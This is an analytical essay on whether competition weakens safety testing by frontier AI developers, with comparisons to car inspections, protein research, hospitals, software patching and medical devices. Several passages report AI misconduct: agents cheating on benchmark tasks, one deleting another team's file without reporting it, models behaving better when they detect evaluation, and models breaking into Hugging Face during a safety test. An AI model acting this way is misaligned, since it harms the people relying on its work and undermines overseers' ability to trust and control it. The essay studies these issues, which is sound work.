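*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. In the early studies, many of these people had never tested a system for fairness. Those who had tested one often did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. Since 2023, more of them have described regular procedures, specialised jobs and tests that begin while a team is still deciding what to build.

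Fairness testing therefore seems to have become more common as generative AI drew many new firms into the market. That counts against the idea that more competition always means less checking. But new laws and public attention were also pushing firms to test, and they might have tested even more without the rush to release products. The early and late studies also interviewed mostly different people, and employees who agree to talk about responsible AI may work for unusually careful companies.

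The review also has some evidence on risk levels, from a few studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Companies in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave it enough support or assigned people with the right expertise. A maker of ranking tools could therefore have a stricter rule than a maker of chatbots and still put little effort into following it. More recent studies of healthcare and finance show improvement in at least one area, with companies now more often making it part of somebody's job to explain a model's decisions.

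None of this research measures the hours that companies spend on safety checks at different levels of risk. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn why a team skipped a test, but the average interview study had 27 participants, too few to show how companies with many rivals differ from those with few.

No published study of ordinary firms appears to have tested whether competition reduces safety checks more for lower-risk products. Such a study would need to compare the hours companies spend on testing with and without a rival, at both levels of risk. The race experiment did not include all four of these conditions.

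The EU's rules will make this information easier to get for ranking tools but not for chatbots. Makers of ranking tools must keep records that an authority will be able to use to check whether testing shrank after a competitor's launch. Researchers will have to ask chatbot makers for their records, and the companies that cut testing most will have the least reason to share them.

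## What the record of frontier AI developers shows

Frontier AI developers find it harder than makers of chatbots or ranking tools to cut testing without outsiders noticing. Their launch dates are public, journalists talk to their staff, and most of them publish a report on how they tested each major model, known as a system card or model card. Outsiders can sometimes see that a company gave its testers less time or released a model before the report was ready, but they have much more difficulty finding out whether a rival was the reason.

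### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the tests were given fewer resources as well as less time (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some researchers at the company also said that it no longer rigorously tested its models for the ability to help create biological weapons.

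The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. Suppose a company spends 26 weeks testing its only release of the year, and in a later year spends one week on each of ten smaller releases. Its testing per release has fallen from 26 weeks to one, but its testing per year has fallen only from 26 weeks to ten. However, if a problem takes testers three weeks to find, they would now miss it in all ten releases.

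OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, through automated tools and tests of nearly finished models. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

The argument about automation has some merit. A program that judges 1,000 answers an hour could get through 3,000 tests in three hours, compared with 500 for the expert in the earlier example, so we can infer little about the number of tests from the number of days. But automation mainly speeds up tests that somebody has already designed. A person looking for a new way to get weapons advice out of a model has to try something, read the answer and think of something else. Testing a nearly finished model also saves time, but the results apply to the released model only if the last changes did not affect its safety.

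Outside testers benefit less from automation because companies limit their access. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some had only days to study a model before release, down from weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limit. If that limit were 1,000 queries a day, a tester could run 5,000 tests in five days. If the model passed them all, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about one in 1,700. In 20 business days, the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations, the tester could run 20,000 tests, and if the model passed them all, the upper bound would fall to about one in 6,700.

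Axios did not say which companies had shortened the time, so the practice could be common or confined to one or two developers. Cost also limited testing. Harder tests use more computing power, and good test material can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that building a tougher cybersecurity test responsibly would mean buying details of unknown software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Testers would face these costs even if only one company were developing frontier models.

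Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, said testing times are short and access is limited because companies let evaluators in voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. A tester who publicly complains about a three-day window may not get to test the next model, so there may be more short windows than anyone has reported.

### Releases treated as lower risk

Developers have several ways to describe a new release as needing less scrutiny than a full frontier model. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental version and published its model card weeks later. The following month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model.

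Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several later cases. It draws on the work of the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Because the group looks for failures, its cases show what has happened but not how often.

| Release | Why it needed less, according to the company | What was missing, late or disputed |
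|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025) | It was experimental | The model card came weeks later |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, April 2025) | It was not a frontier model | There was no system card |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI, 2025) | It was designed for coding | It exceeded xAI's own limit on lying |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | The rule applied only to models that can also work alone for long periods | Its safeguards may have fallen short of OpenAI's framework |
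| Gemini 3 Deep Think update (Google, February 2026) | It ran on a model that Google had already evaluated | Google pointed to the older model's evaluations |

xAI's case is the simplest because the company had set a number. Under its framework of August 2025, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher replies that lying may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do, than in one that only talks. xAI's next example, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%, just within the limit.

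GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, that rating appeared to require safeguards against the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was clear.

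If OpenAI's reading is right, a model needs the safeguards only once it shows an ability that the company can't reliably test for. A weak test would then reduce OpenAI's duties, so the company would have little commercial reason to build a better one.

Google had promised a new evaluation whenever an update materially improved performance. The Deep Think update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that it had run further safety tests before launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, users had access to a new frontier model for seven days before Google published a report on it.

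A company may have run the tests even if its report is missing or late. Google may well have run the additional evaluations it mentioned, and OpenAI may have tested GPT-4.1 thoroughly but seen no need to publish the results. Publication still matters because a company that expects outsiders to read its results has more reason to do the tests well.

In several of these cases, the companies had found reasons to apply lighter treatment to strong models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models available when it came out, GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's most advanced coding model, and the Deep Think update more than doubled its predecessor's score on a difficult test. These cases resemble that of a provider claiming a lower tier under the EU AI Act. They offer little evidence of how developers treat products that really are low-risk, which campaigners and journalists seldom investigate.

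### Smaller models and cheating rates

Independent tests are one way to compare large models with small ones. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and publishes results there for 78 models. One of the tests measures how often an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

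| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A cheating rate measures a result, and the same effort can produce very different results, so OpenAI's lower rate doesn't show that it put far more effort into preventing cheating than Google did. Suppose one company works for 1,000 hours and reduces its model's cheating from 60% to 20%, while another works for 100 hours and reduces its model's from 5% to 4%. The second model cheats much less, although its developer did a tenth of the work. A model's initial cheating rate depends partly on training, because developers reward models for passing tests, and models can learn to earn the reward without doing the task.

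The ranking also depends on the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated. Some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so a low cheating rate may partly reflect better behaviour during tests than in ordinary use.

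Google's three models differ from one another more than Gemini 4 Neon differs from OpenAI's best model. All three came from one company facing the same competition, so competition cannot by itself explain the differences among them. Google may have put less effort into some of these models, or they may have been harder to fix.

OpenAI's two models allow a closer comparison because the tracker gives both the same date, 17 November 2026. Sol, the cheaper one, did slightly worse than Astra on cheating and on both misuse tests that Gray Swan features. Attackers seeking help with chemical weapons got past Sol's safeguards in 2.3% of attempts, compared with 1.4% for Astra. For biological weapons, the rates were 3.3% for Sol and 2.9% for Astra. These small differences give little reason to think that OpenAI neglected its cheaper model.

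At the time, Gray Swan listed 16 results for Astra, the flagship, and nine for Sol, even though it was not trying to beat a rival model to market. Testers may give cheaper models less attention simply because they find them less interesting, and the same could happen at a developer.

### Models that stay inside the company

A model that a company uses only internally can still do harm, even though it has no customers and often no public report. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. Axios quoted Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, as saying, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Hobbhahn and others want outside testing to begin during training.

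Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies described these models as difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some staff want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would also leave outsiders with the least visibility into the most capable models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

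Internal use can create more exposure than the few thousand employees with access would suggest, because agents can carry out far more tasks than their users could. Competition also matters for internal use, because companies use their newest models to help develop the next ones. Every week of checks before internal use slows their research, even if no customer is waiting.

No developer has published its testing hours for both internal and released models, so outsiders cannot tell whether internal models get less testing.

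### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies take competitors' behavior into account. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. The revision made headlines because, as *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported, OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The revision also allowed OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

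There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever model refuses least often. Once a rival's model answers nearly everything, strict filters on OpenAI's model prevent few attacks and still inconvenience honest users. The argument is much weaker for harms that each model causes separately. Even if a rival's agents delete customers' files, OpenAI can still protect its own customers by preventing its agents from doing the same.

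The condition that a company stay more careful than its rival also requires little when the rival is careless. If the rival's safeguards block 60% of attacks, a company whose safeguards block 99% could let that fall to 70% and still meet the condition. If several companies adopted the same clause, they could all weaken their safeguards towards the level of the least careful developer, unless they took the condition about overall risk seriously.

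Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment, according to Gallagher. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* describes the change as narrowing the conditions for a delay and quotes the new text, under which Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

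Under this clause, Anthropic's promise to delay is strongest when a delay would set it back least. This is similar to the race models, in which a developer that is far ahead can do more safety work and still win. Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant. If two developers are level and both follow this rule, neither has promised to delay.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. He said staff were under "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" because reaching a threshold could have forced a very expensive slowdown. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

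Karnofsky's account is evidence that strict tiers can discourage honest ratings. A company has more reason to want a low rating when a high one carries heavier consequences, and competition from rivals makes those consequences heavier still. Softening the consequences makes it easier for a company to give an honest rating, but that rating then achieves less. An outside body could decide the rating instead, so that the strict consequences could stay in place.

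Legal duties can have a similar effect when companies write the rules themselves. Just before California's law on safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher finds this document much less detailed than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. California can therefore enforce only vague promises, because the detailed ones remain voluntary.

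### Delays and other signs of caution

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage from his announcement. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

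This is the clearest evidence against the view that no frontier developer will give up time for safety while it has close rivals. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company's closest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up almost half its lead. Anthropic itself benefits in part, because a stolen model would help its competitors, but the work on alignment is harder to explain by self-interest.

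Outsiders cannot check what Anthropic would have done otherwise. Archimedes, a commenter on the same page, asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception after such a public statement.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect Anthropic's delay in pretraining to have little effect on when AI becomes dangerous. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that in their model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

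Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making AI more capable. In the meantime, researchers would use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If Anthropic did this throughout a period of rapid progress, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model predicts that the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would arrive 37 days later. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

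These forecasts do not show whether competition reduces safety effort. Six weeks of security work is a real increase in effort even if it moves the arrival of dangerous AI by only three days. A developer could sincerely accept an expensive delay and still leave the world almost as exposed as before.

OpenAI also says it has become more cautious. A spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. It is too early to say whether they will. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told the same reporter that they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

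Competition can also reward caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's responsible practices to attract staff. Amodei says that candidates who accept a job because of one of these practices are asked to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in promoting this account, but also accepts that commercial competition creates a real race to the bottom.

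Customers may respond too. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department stopped using Claude. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, but Axios reported that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days. Consumers had heard about this public dispute, but they are much less likely to hear that a company spent two extra weeks on testing.

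Investors did not punish the November delay either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One day's share price is weak evidence, especially since the shares had fallen below their original price the week before, but the rise does not fit the idea that markets force every developer to hurry.

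### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its message as "police yourselves".

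On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force set the first deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the White House's wording. By 31 December 2026 each company should form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. The companies should also announce by then how they will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board "will aim" to meet by then to review whether the company has kept to the accord.

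Under a shared deadline, a company that hires an auditor in December does not fall behind five major rivals doing the same. But the accord does not cover Chinese developers, and it is not legally enforceable if one of the six companies decides to hurry. The deadlines also do not specify how long an auditor gets to examine a model, or whether the audit covers previews, cheaper versions and internal models.

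Gallagher warns that auditing achieves little when a company has written itself an undemanding standard, because the company will pass. New York's hiring law was so undemanding that some employers met it with audits of randomly generated scores. Anthropic has gone further than hiring an auditor and has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. They could notice a test being shortened while it was happening.

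### Whether competition was the cause

OpenAI spent less time testing its models as more companies began to compete with it, which is consistent with the worry that competition weakens safety checks. But over the same period, automated testing improved, models came out more often, and testers gained experience. Any of these changes could have shortened testing even without competition, and every frontier developer has competitors, so there is none to use as a comparison.

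People inside the companies say that competition affects them. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They are well placed to know, but they were also asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development, and the case for that is stronger if no company can slow down by itself. Executives also have a reason to blame rivals, because it sounds better to say that competitors forced a company to weaken its policy than to say that the policy had become too expensive.

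Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, does not accept competition as an excuse. He told Axios that the companies had created the race themselves by spending years stalling regulation that would have bound all of them.

None of the companies cited rivals when explaining the disputed releases. Google called one model experimental and another already tested, xAI said its limit did not apply to coding, and OpenAI disagreed about the meaning of its own rule. Rivalry may have made these interpretations more attractive, and in the race experiment people tended to make an unsafe choice after their rival had made one. But a company that simply wanted revenue sooner would also prefer the interpretation that let it launch on time.

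The cases provide even less evidence about whether competition weakens safety checks on lower-risk models more than on higher-risk ones. Developers' logs should record when they evaluated their flagship and minor models and for how long, but no developer has published this information in a form that researchers could compare with rivals' launch dates.

Anthropic's waiting period comes closest to showing what a developer would do under less competitive pressure. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, but Anthropic will wait only 14 days on its own. The company is therefore willing to wait at least four times as long if its rivals must do the same. Fear of falling behind would explain the difference well. However, Anthropic calls its own version an experiment and a first step, and it is much easier for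 a company to propose a long wait than to carry one out.

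## What other industries show about competition and safety checks

Many industries older than AI have thousands of firms and official records of how each one performed. Some of these firms have six local competitors and others have none, so researchers can compare similar firms with and without a rival, which the AI record does not allow.

### Garages that pass too many cars

Vehicle inspection is the closest match to an outside safety check. New York State requires emissions tests and licenses private garages to perform them. It also fixes the price, so a garage cannot attract customers by charging less. Most owners want their car to pass, and the garage wants their repair business, which can be worth over $2,000 a year per car.

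*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. The study also compared pass rates at garages with different numbers of other garages within 0.2 miles, for cars of the same model, age and mileage in the same part of the state. Each extra garage nearby was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Because only 7% of cars fail, that amounts to roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

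The main threat to this result is that crowded areas may differ in other ways. Their cars may be in better condition, or mechanics who work close together may teach each other tricks. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 garages that test only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these garages fell by about 0.8 points per neighbour, whereas a perfect comparison group would have shown no relationship. Something else about crowded areas therefore seems to affect the results. If it also lowers pass rates at ordinary garages, the true effect of competition is larger than the estimate.

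A difference in the rules for older and newer cars allows a better check. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's onboard computer before the test, but this leaves several "readiness indicators" unset until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two unset indicators for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one for newer cars, so cheating was easier with the older ones. An extra neighbouring station raised the pass rate by 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and had almost no effect for the newer ones.

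This comes close to the worry about light risk tiers, since the harm from competition appeared where the rule was looser. But the looser rule covered older cars, which tend to pollute more and so were not the low-risk group. Older cars also fail more often, which gives a lenient garage more chances to help a car pass, so the looser rule may be only part of the explanation.

New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. They had good reason to, as 40% of them closed within a year. A new garage with no rivals nearby was stricter than an established one, and it became more lenient only when it had about five. Bennett and colleagues describe new garages as leading a race to the bottom, which seems too strong given their own estimates.

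None of this happened for lack of inspectors. In 2010 the state audited every garage at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

### What the first rival changes

The effect was far larger in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each town. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied 13 local markets that the government opened to an additional firm. They tracked cars at least ten years old by number plate across over 15 million inspections, which let them compare the same car at the same station before and after the new firm arrived. Towns where the number of firms stayed the same served as a control group.

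When a competing station opened, a car's chance of passing the whole inspection rose by about ten percentage points. Pass rates for the emissions and safety tests each rose by about five points. Since 90% of cars had been passing the emissions test, that rise cut emissions failures by about half. The change began about six months before the new station opened, presumably because the existing firm knew it was coming and wanted a reputation for easy passes.

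Most of the damage came with the first rival, and further rivals added little. That could explain why the effect in New York was so small. Many garages there with no rival within two blocks probably had several within a short drive. When Barahona and colleagues applied a version of the New York method to Santiago, where drivers already have many stations to choose from, they found virtually no effect.

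The study covers only thirteen markets, and the government mostly added firms where the number of cars was growing, so other things may have been changing too. The estimates adjust for each station's long-term trend, and without that adjustment they are smaller and less precise. Still, two other measurements support the main finding. Inspections, which used to take 25 minutes, became about a quarter shorter. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20%, although this estimate is imprecise and the effect fades after two years. Road accidents did not increase, perhaps because drivers notice bad brakes even when a car has passed inspection.

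Barahona and colleagues propose giving each town to a single inspection firm, chosen by public tender, so that firms compete for the contract but not for individual drivers. In a rough calculation for Santiago, they estimate that vehicle emissions are 31% higher with competing firms than with a single firm, and would be 56% higher with no inspections. By this estimate, competition eliminates more than half of the emissions reduction that honest inspection could achieve. If a single firm is politically impossible, they suggest assigning drivers to stations and taxing those who switch.

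### Results just inside the limit

Manipulation also leaves traces in test scores. If testers are honest, the number of cars should change smoothly from one emissions reading to the next, with no jump at the legal limit. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found a sharp drop at the limit. When the state tightened its standard, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. The suddenness of the change suggests that testers were adjusting the results, though repairs might explain some of it.

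A regulator could look for the same pattern in AI. One model scoring 49% against a limit of 50%, as xAI's did on its lying test, proves nothing, but it would be hard to explain by chance if fifty models from different developers had scores bunched just inside a limit and hardly any had scores just outside it. The regulator could plot training compute in the same way, although bunching just below that threshold would be legal and would not mean that anyone had falsified a measurement.

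Carmakers have also cheated on emissions. Volkswagen installed devices that could detect when a car was being tested and change how it ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that links fiercer competition to more cheating across the industry. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models available to buyers. They inferred the cheating from a statistical model, so the result depends on how well that model accounts for other differences between cars.

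### Races to publish first

Garages are lenient because their customers ask them to be. Scientists face a different pressure, because they can lose most of the credit for a discovery if another team publishes first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines this pressure among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the experiment could resolve.

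Hill and Stein first predicted how many citations each structure would receive, using only what scientists knew about the protein beforehand. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th. The higher-ranked projects were 60% more likely to be part of a race. Teams finished them more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

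Hill and Stein checked whether quality was lower for promising proteins because they are harder to work on, rather than because teams were racing. Adjusting for measures of difficulty barely changed the result. They also looked at publicly funded teams that are tasked with depositing a wide variety of structures and care less about publishing first. Quality fell less steeply with a protein's promise in these teams' work, though it should have fallen just as steeply if difficulty were the whole explanation.

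In a separate survey, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition scientists believed a project faced. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This is the only evidence from these industries based on randomly assigned competition, but the scientists were answering a survey and had no real discovery at stake.

Other teams eventually restored most of the lost quality by redoing the work, but this cost more than it would have for the first team to slow down. Hill and Stein estimate that, at roughly $120,000 per structure, the repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

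The most important projects were the most rushed, because they attracted the most rivals. This is the opposite of the worry that low-risk products would lose more of their testing. In the earlier example of one firm with two products, a week of delay cost the same for both, so the chatbot lost a larger share of its testing. If the firm gains much more from releasing the more consequential product early, that product can lose the larger share instead.

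### Two rounds of competition among English hospitals

England has tried competition between its public hospitals twice, under different rules and with opposite results.

In the 1990s, hospitals competed mainly on price, and buyers had little information about the quality of care. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, measured competition by the number of hospitals within a 30-minute drive and quality by the death rate after heart attacks. The death rate was higher in areas with more competition. The gap was widest around 1995, when the government was promoting competition hardest. The government began to discourage competition after 1997.

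But waiting times fell where there was more competition, according to the published version of the study. Propper and colleagues conclude that hospitals in competitive markets cut back on aspects of quality that nobody was measuring. Heart attack patients are emergencies and rarely choose their hospital, so other services may have improved enough to outweigh the extra deaths, but the study could not test this.

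In 2006 the government tried again, this time requiring doctors to offer patients a choice of at least five hospitals. A website helped patients compare them, and hospitals received a set payment for each diagnosis. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) summarises a study of these reforms by Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, who also worked on the earlier research. For every 1,000 heart attack patients, 23 more survived at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least. The hospitals achieved this without a detectable increase in spending.

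Both studies compare hospitals in crowded areas with isolated ones as government policy changed. City hospitals might have been changing for other reasons, such as getting new treatments first. But a fixed difference between city and country hospitals could not explain why competition appeared harmful in one decade and helpful in the next.

It is harder to say which part of the 2006 reforms made the difference, because patients got better information and hospitals also stopped competing on price. Fixed prices alone aren't enough to protect quality. New York fixed the price of an emissions test, and garages competed by being lenient. When firms can't compete on price, they compete on whatever else customers want. Hospitals therefore compete on survival, among other things, because patients want to live, while garages compete on how easily they pass cars because owners want a certificate.

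### How fast software firms fix security flaws

Software is closer to AI than cars or hospitals are, and the evidence there is also divided. Several firms often discover that their products share a security flaw, which lets researchers compare how quickly each firm releases an update that fixes it.

*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) estimated that competition for customers brought a patch forward by 52 days on average. Firms also had a reason to be ready when others released their patches, because a patch reveals the flaw to attackers. The paper estimated that this pressure brought patches forward by another 24 days. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found both effects again, and found that pressure also came from firms in different markets that shared the flaw.

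A flaw that affects many firms may also be more serious or get more publicity, in which case the firms would hurry to fix it anyway. Patching happens after release, so a firm could skip tests to launch early, fix the problems quickly when customers complain, and still look very good in these data.

In the web browser market, by contrast, firms released patches faster when they had fewer competitors, although a very dominant firm was slower. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, found this pattern in 586 browser flaws that firms fixed between 2007 and 2016. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, reached a similar conclusion with data from 2009 to 2018. Both results come from one market with four major browsers, whose shares shifted gradually, so it is hard to separate the effect of concentration from the effects of everything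 else that changed over ten years.

Jo's explanation is that browsers are free, so firms attract users through quality, and each firm's reward for better security shrinks as more firms divide the market. In Jo's model, with *n* equal firms, the security level that each one chooses is proportional to

√(*n* − 1) / *n*

In Jo's formula, a browser maker with no rivals invests nothing in security, since its users have nowhere else to go. If investment with two firms is 100, it is 80 with five and 60 with ten. In Tsoy's model of competing shops, each shop also invests less in safety training as the number of rivals grows, but a shop without close competitors invests the most. The first rival has the largest effect in both Jo's formula and the Chilean data, but it gives a browser maker its only reason to invest in security, while it gives a car inspector a reason to stop being honest.

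### Medical devices that resemble older ones

The United States gives many medical devices a lighter route to market. The maker shows the Food and Drug Administration that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial, rather than proving independently that it is safe and effective. The riskiest devices generally need full approval, which requires much stronger evidence. Many AI-enabled devices, such as programs that check medical scans for signs of disease, have taken the lighter route.

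The EU's Code of Practice has a similar route for AI models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Both routes save work on minor revisions, but they can let small differences add up. Suppose each new version fails 5% more often than the last, too small a change for a light comparison to detect. After ten versions, the failure rate would be 63% higher, even though each version had seemed as safe as the one before. Comparing each version with the original as well would reveal the increase.

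It is tempting to judge the lighter route by how often its devices are later recalled, but a recall requires both a defect and someone who finds it. Take an invented example with 1,000 devices on each route:

| | Lighter route | Full approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices with a serious defect | 60 | 40 |
| Share of defects that someone finds | 50% | 90% |
| Recalls | 30 | 36 |

The fully approved devices are safer but have more recalls because doctors and regulators watch them more closely. A higher recall rate for AI devices without clinical testing would be hard to interpret for the same reason. It could mean that the missing tests would have caught the defects, that the devices came from small, less experienced companies, or that hospitals watched them more closely. Comparing similar devices in use for the same length of time would help, as would independently testing a random sample from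 each route.

### When competition helps

Economists have found that competition raises quality in many ordinary markets. Jo lists studies of airlines, banks, hotels and legal services that all support this. One might conclude that competition helps when buyers can see how safe a product or service is and hurts when they cannot.

| Market | What wins business or credit | How visible the quality is | Effect of more competition |
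|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests, New York | A pass | Owners see the pass, while others breathe the pollution | Slightly more lenient |
| Vehicle inspections, Chile | A pass | The same, though drivers may notice bad brakes | Much more lenient |
| Protein structures | Publishing first | Public quality scores | Faster, lower-quality work |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Low prices and short waits | Waits visible, quality of care mostly not | More heart attack deaths |
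| English hospitals, after 2006 | Attracting patients at fixed prices | Partly visible | Fewer heart attack deaths |
| Business and consumer software | Customers who compare vendors | Partly visible | Faster patches |
| Web browsers | Attracting users to a free product | Partly visible | Slower patches, unless one firm dominates |

The hospital evidence fits this rule well. The 1990s study is especially helpful because it found that competition shortened waits while increasing deaths, a less visible measure of quality, in the same health service over the same period.

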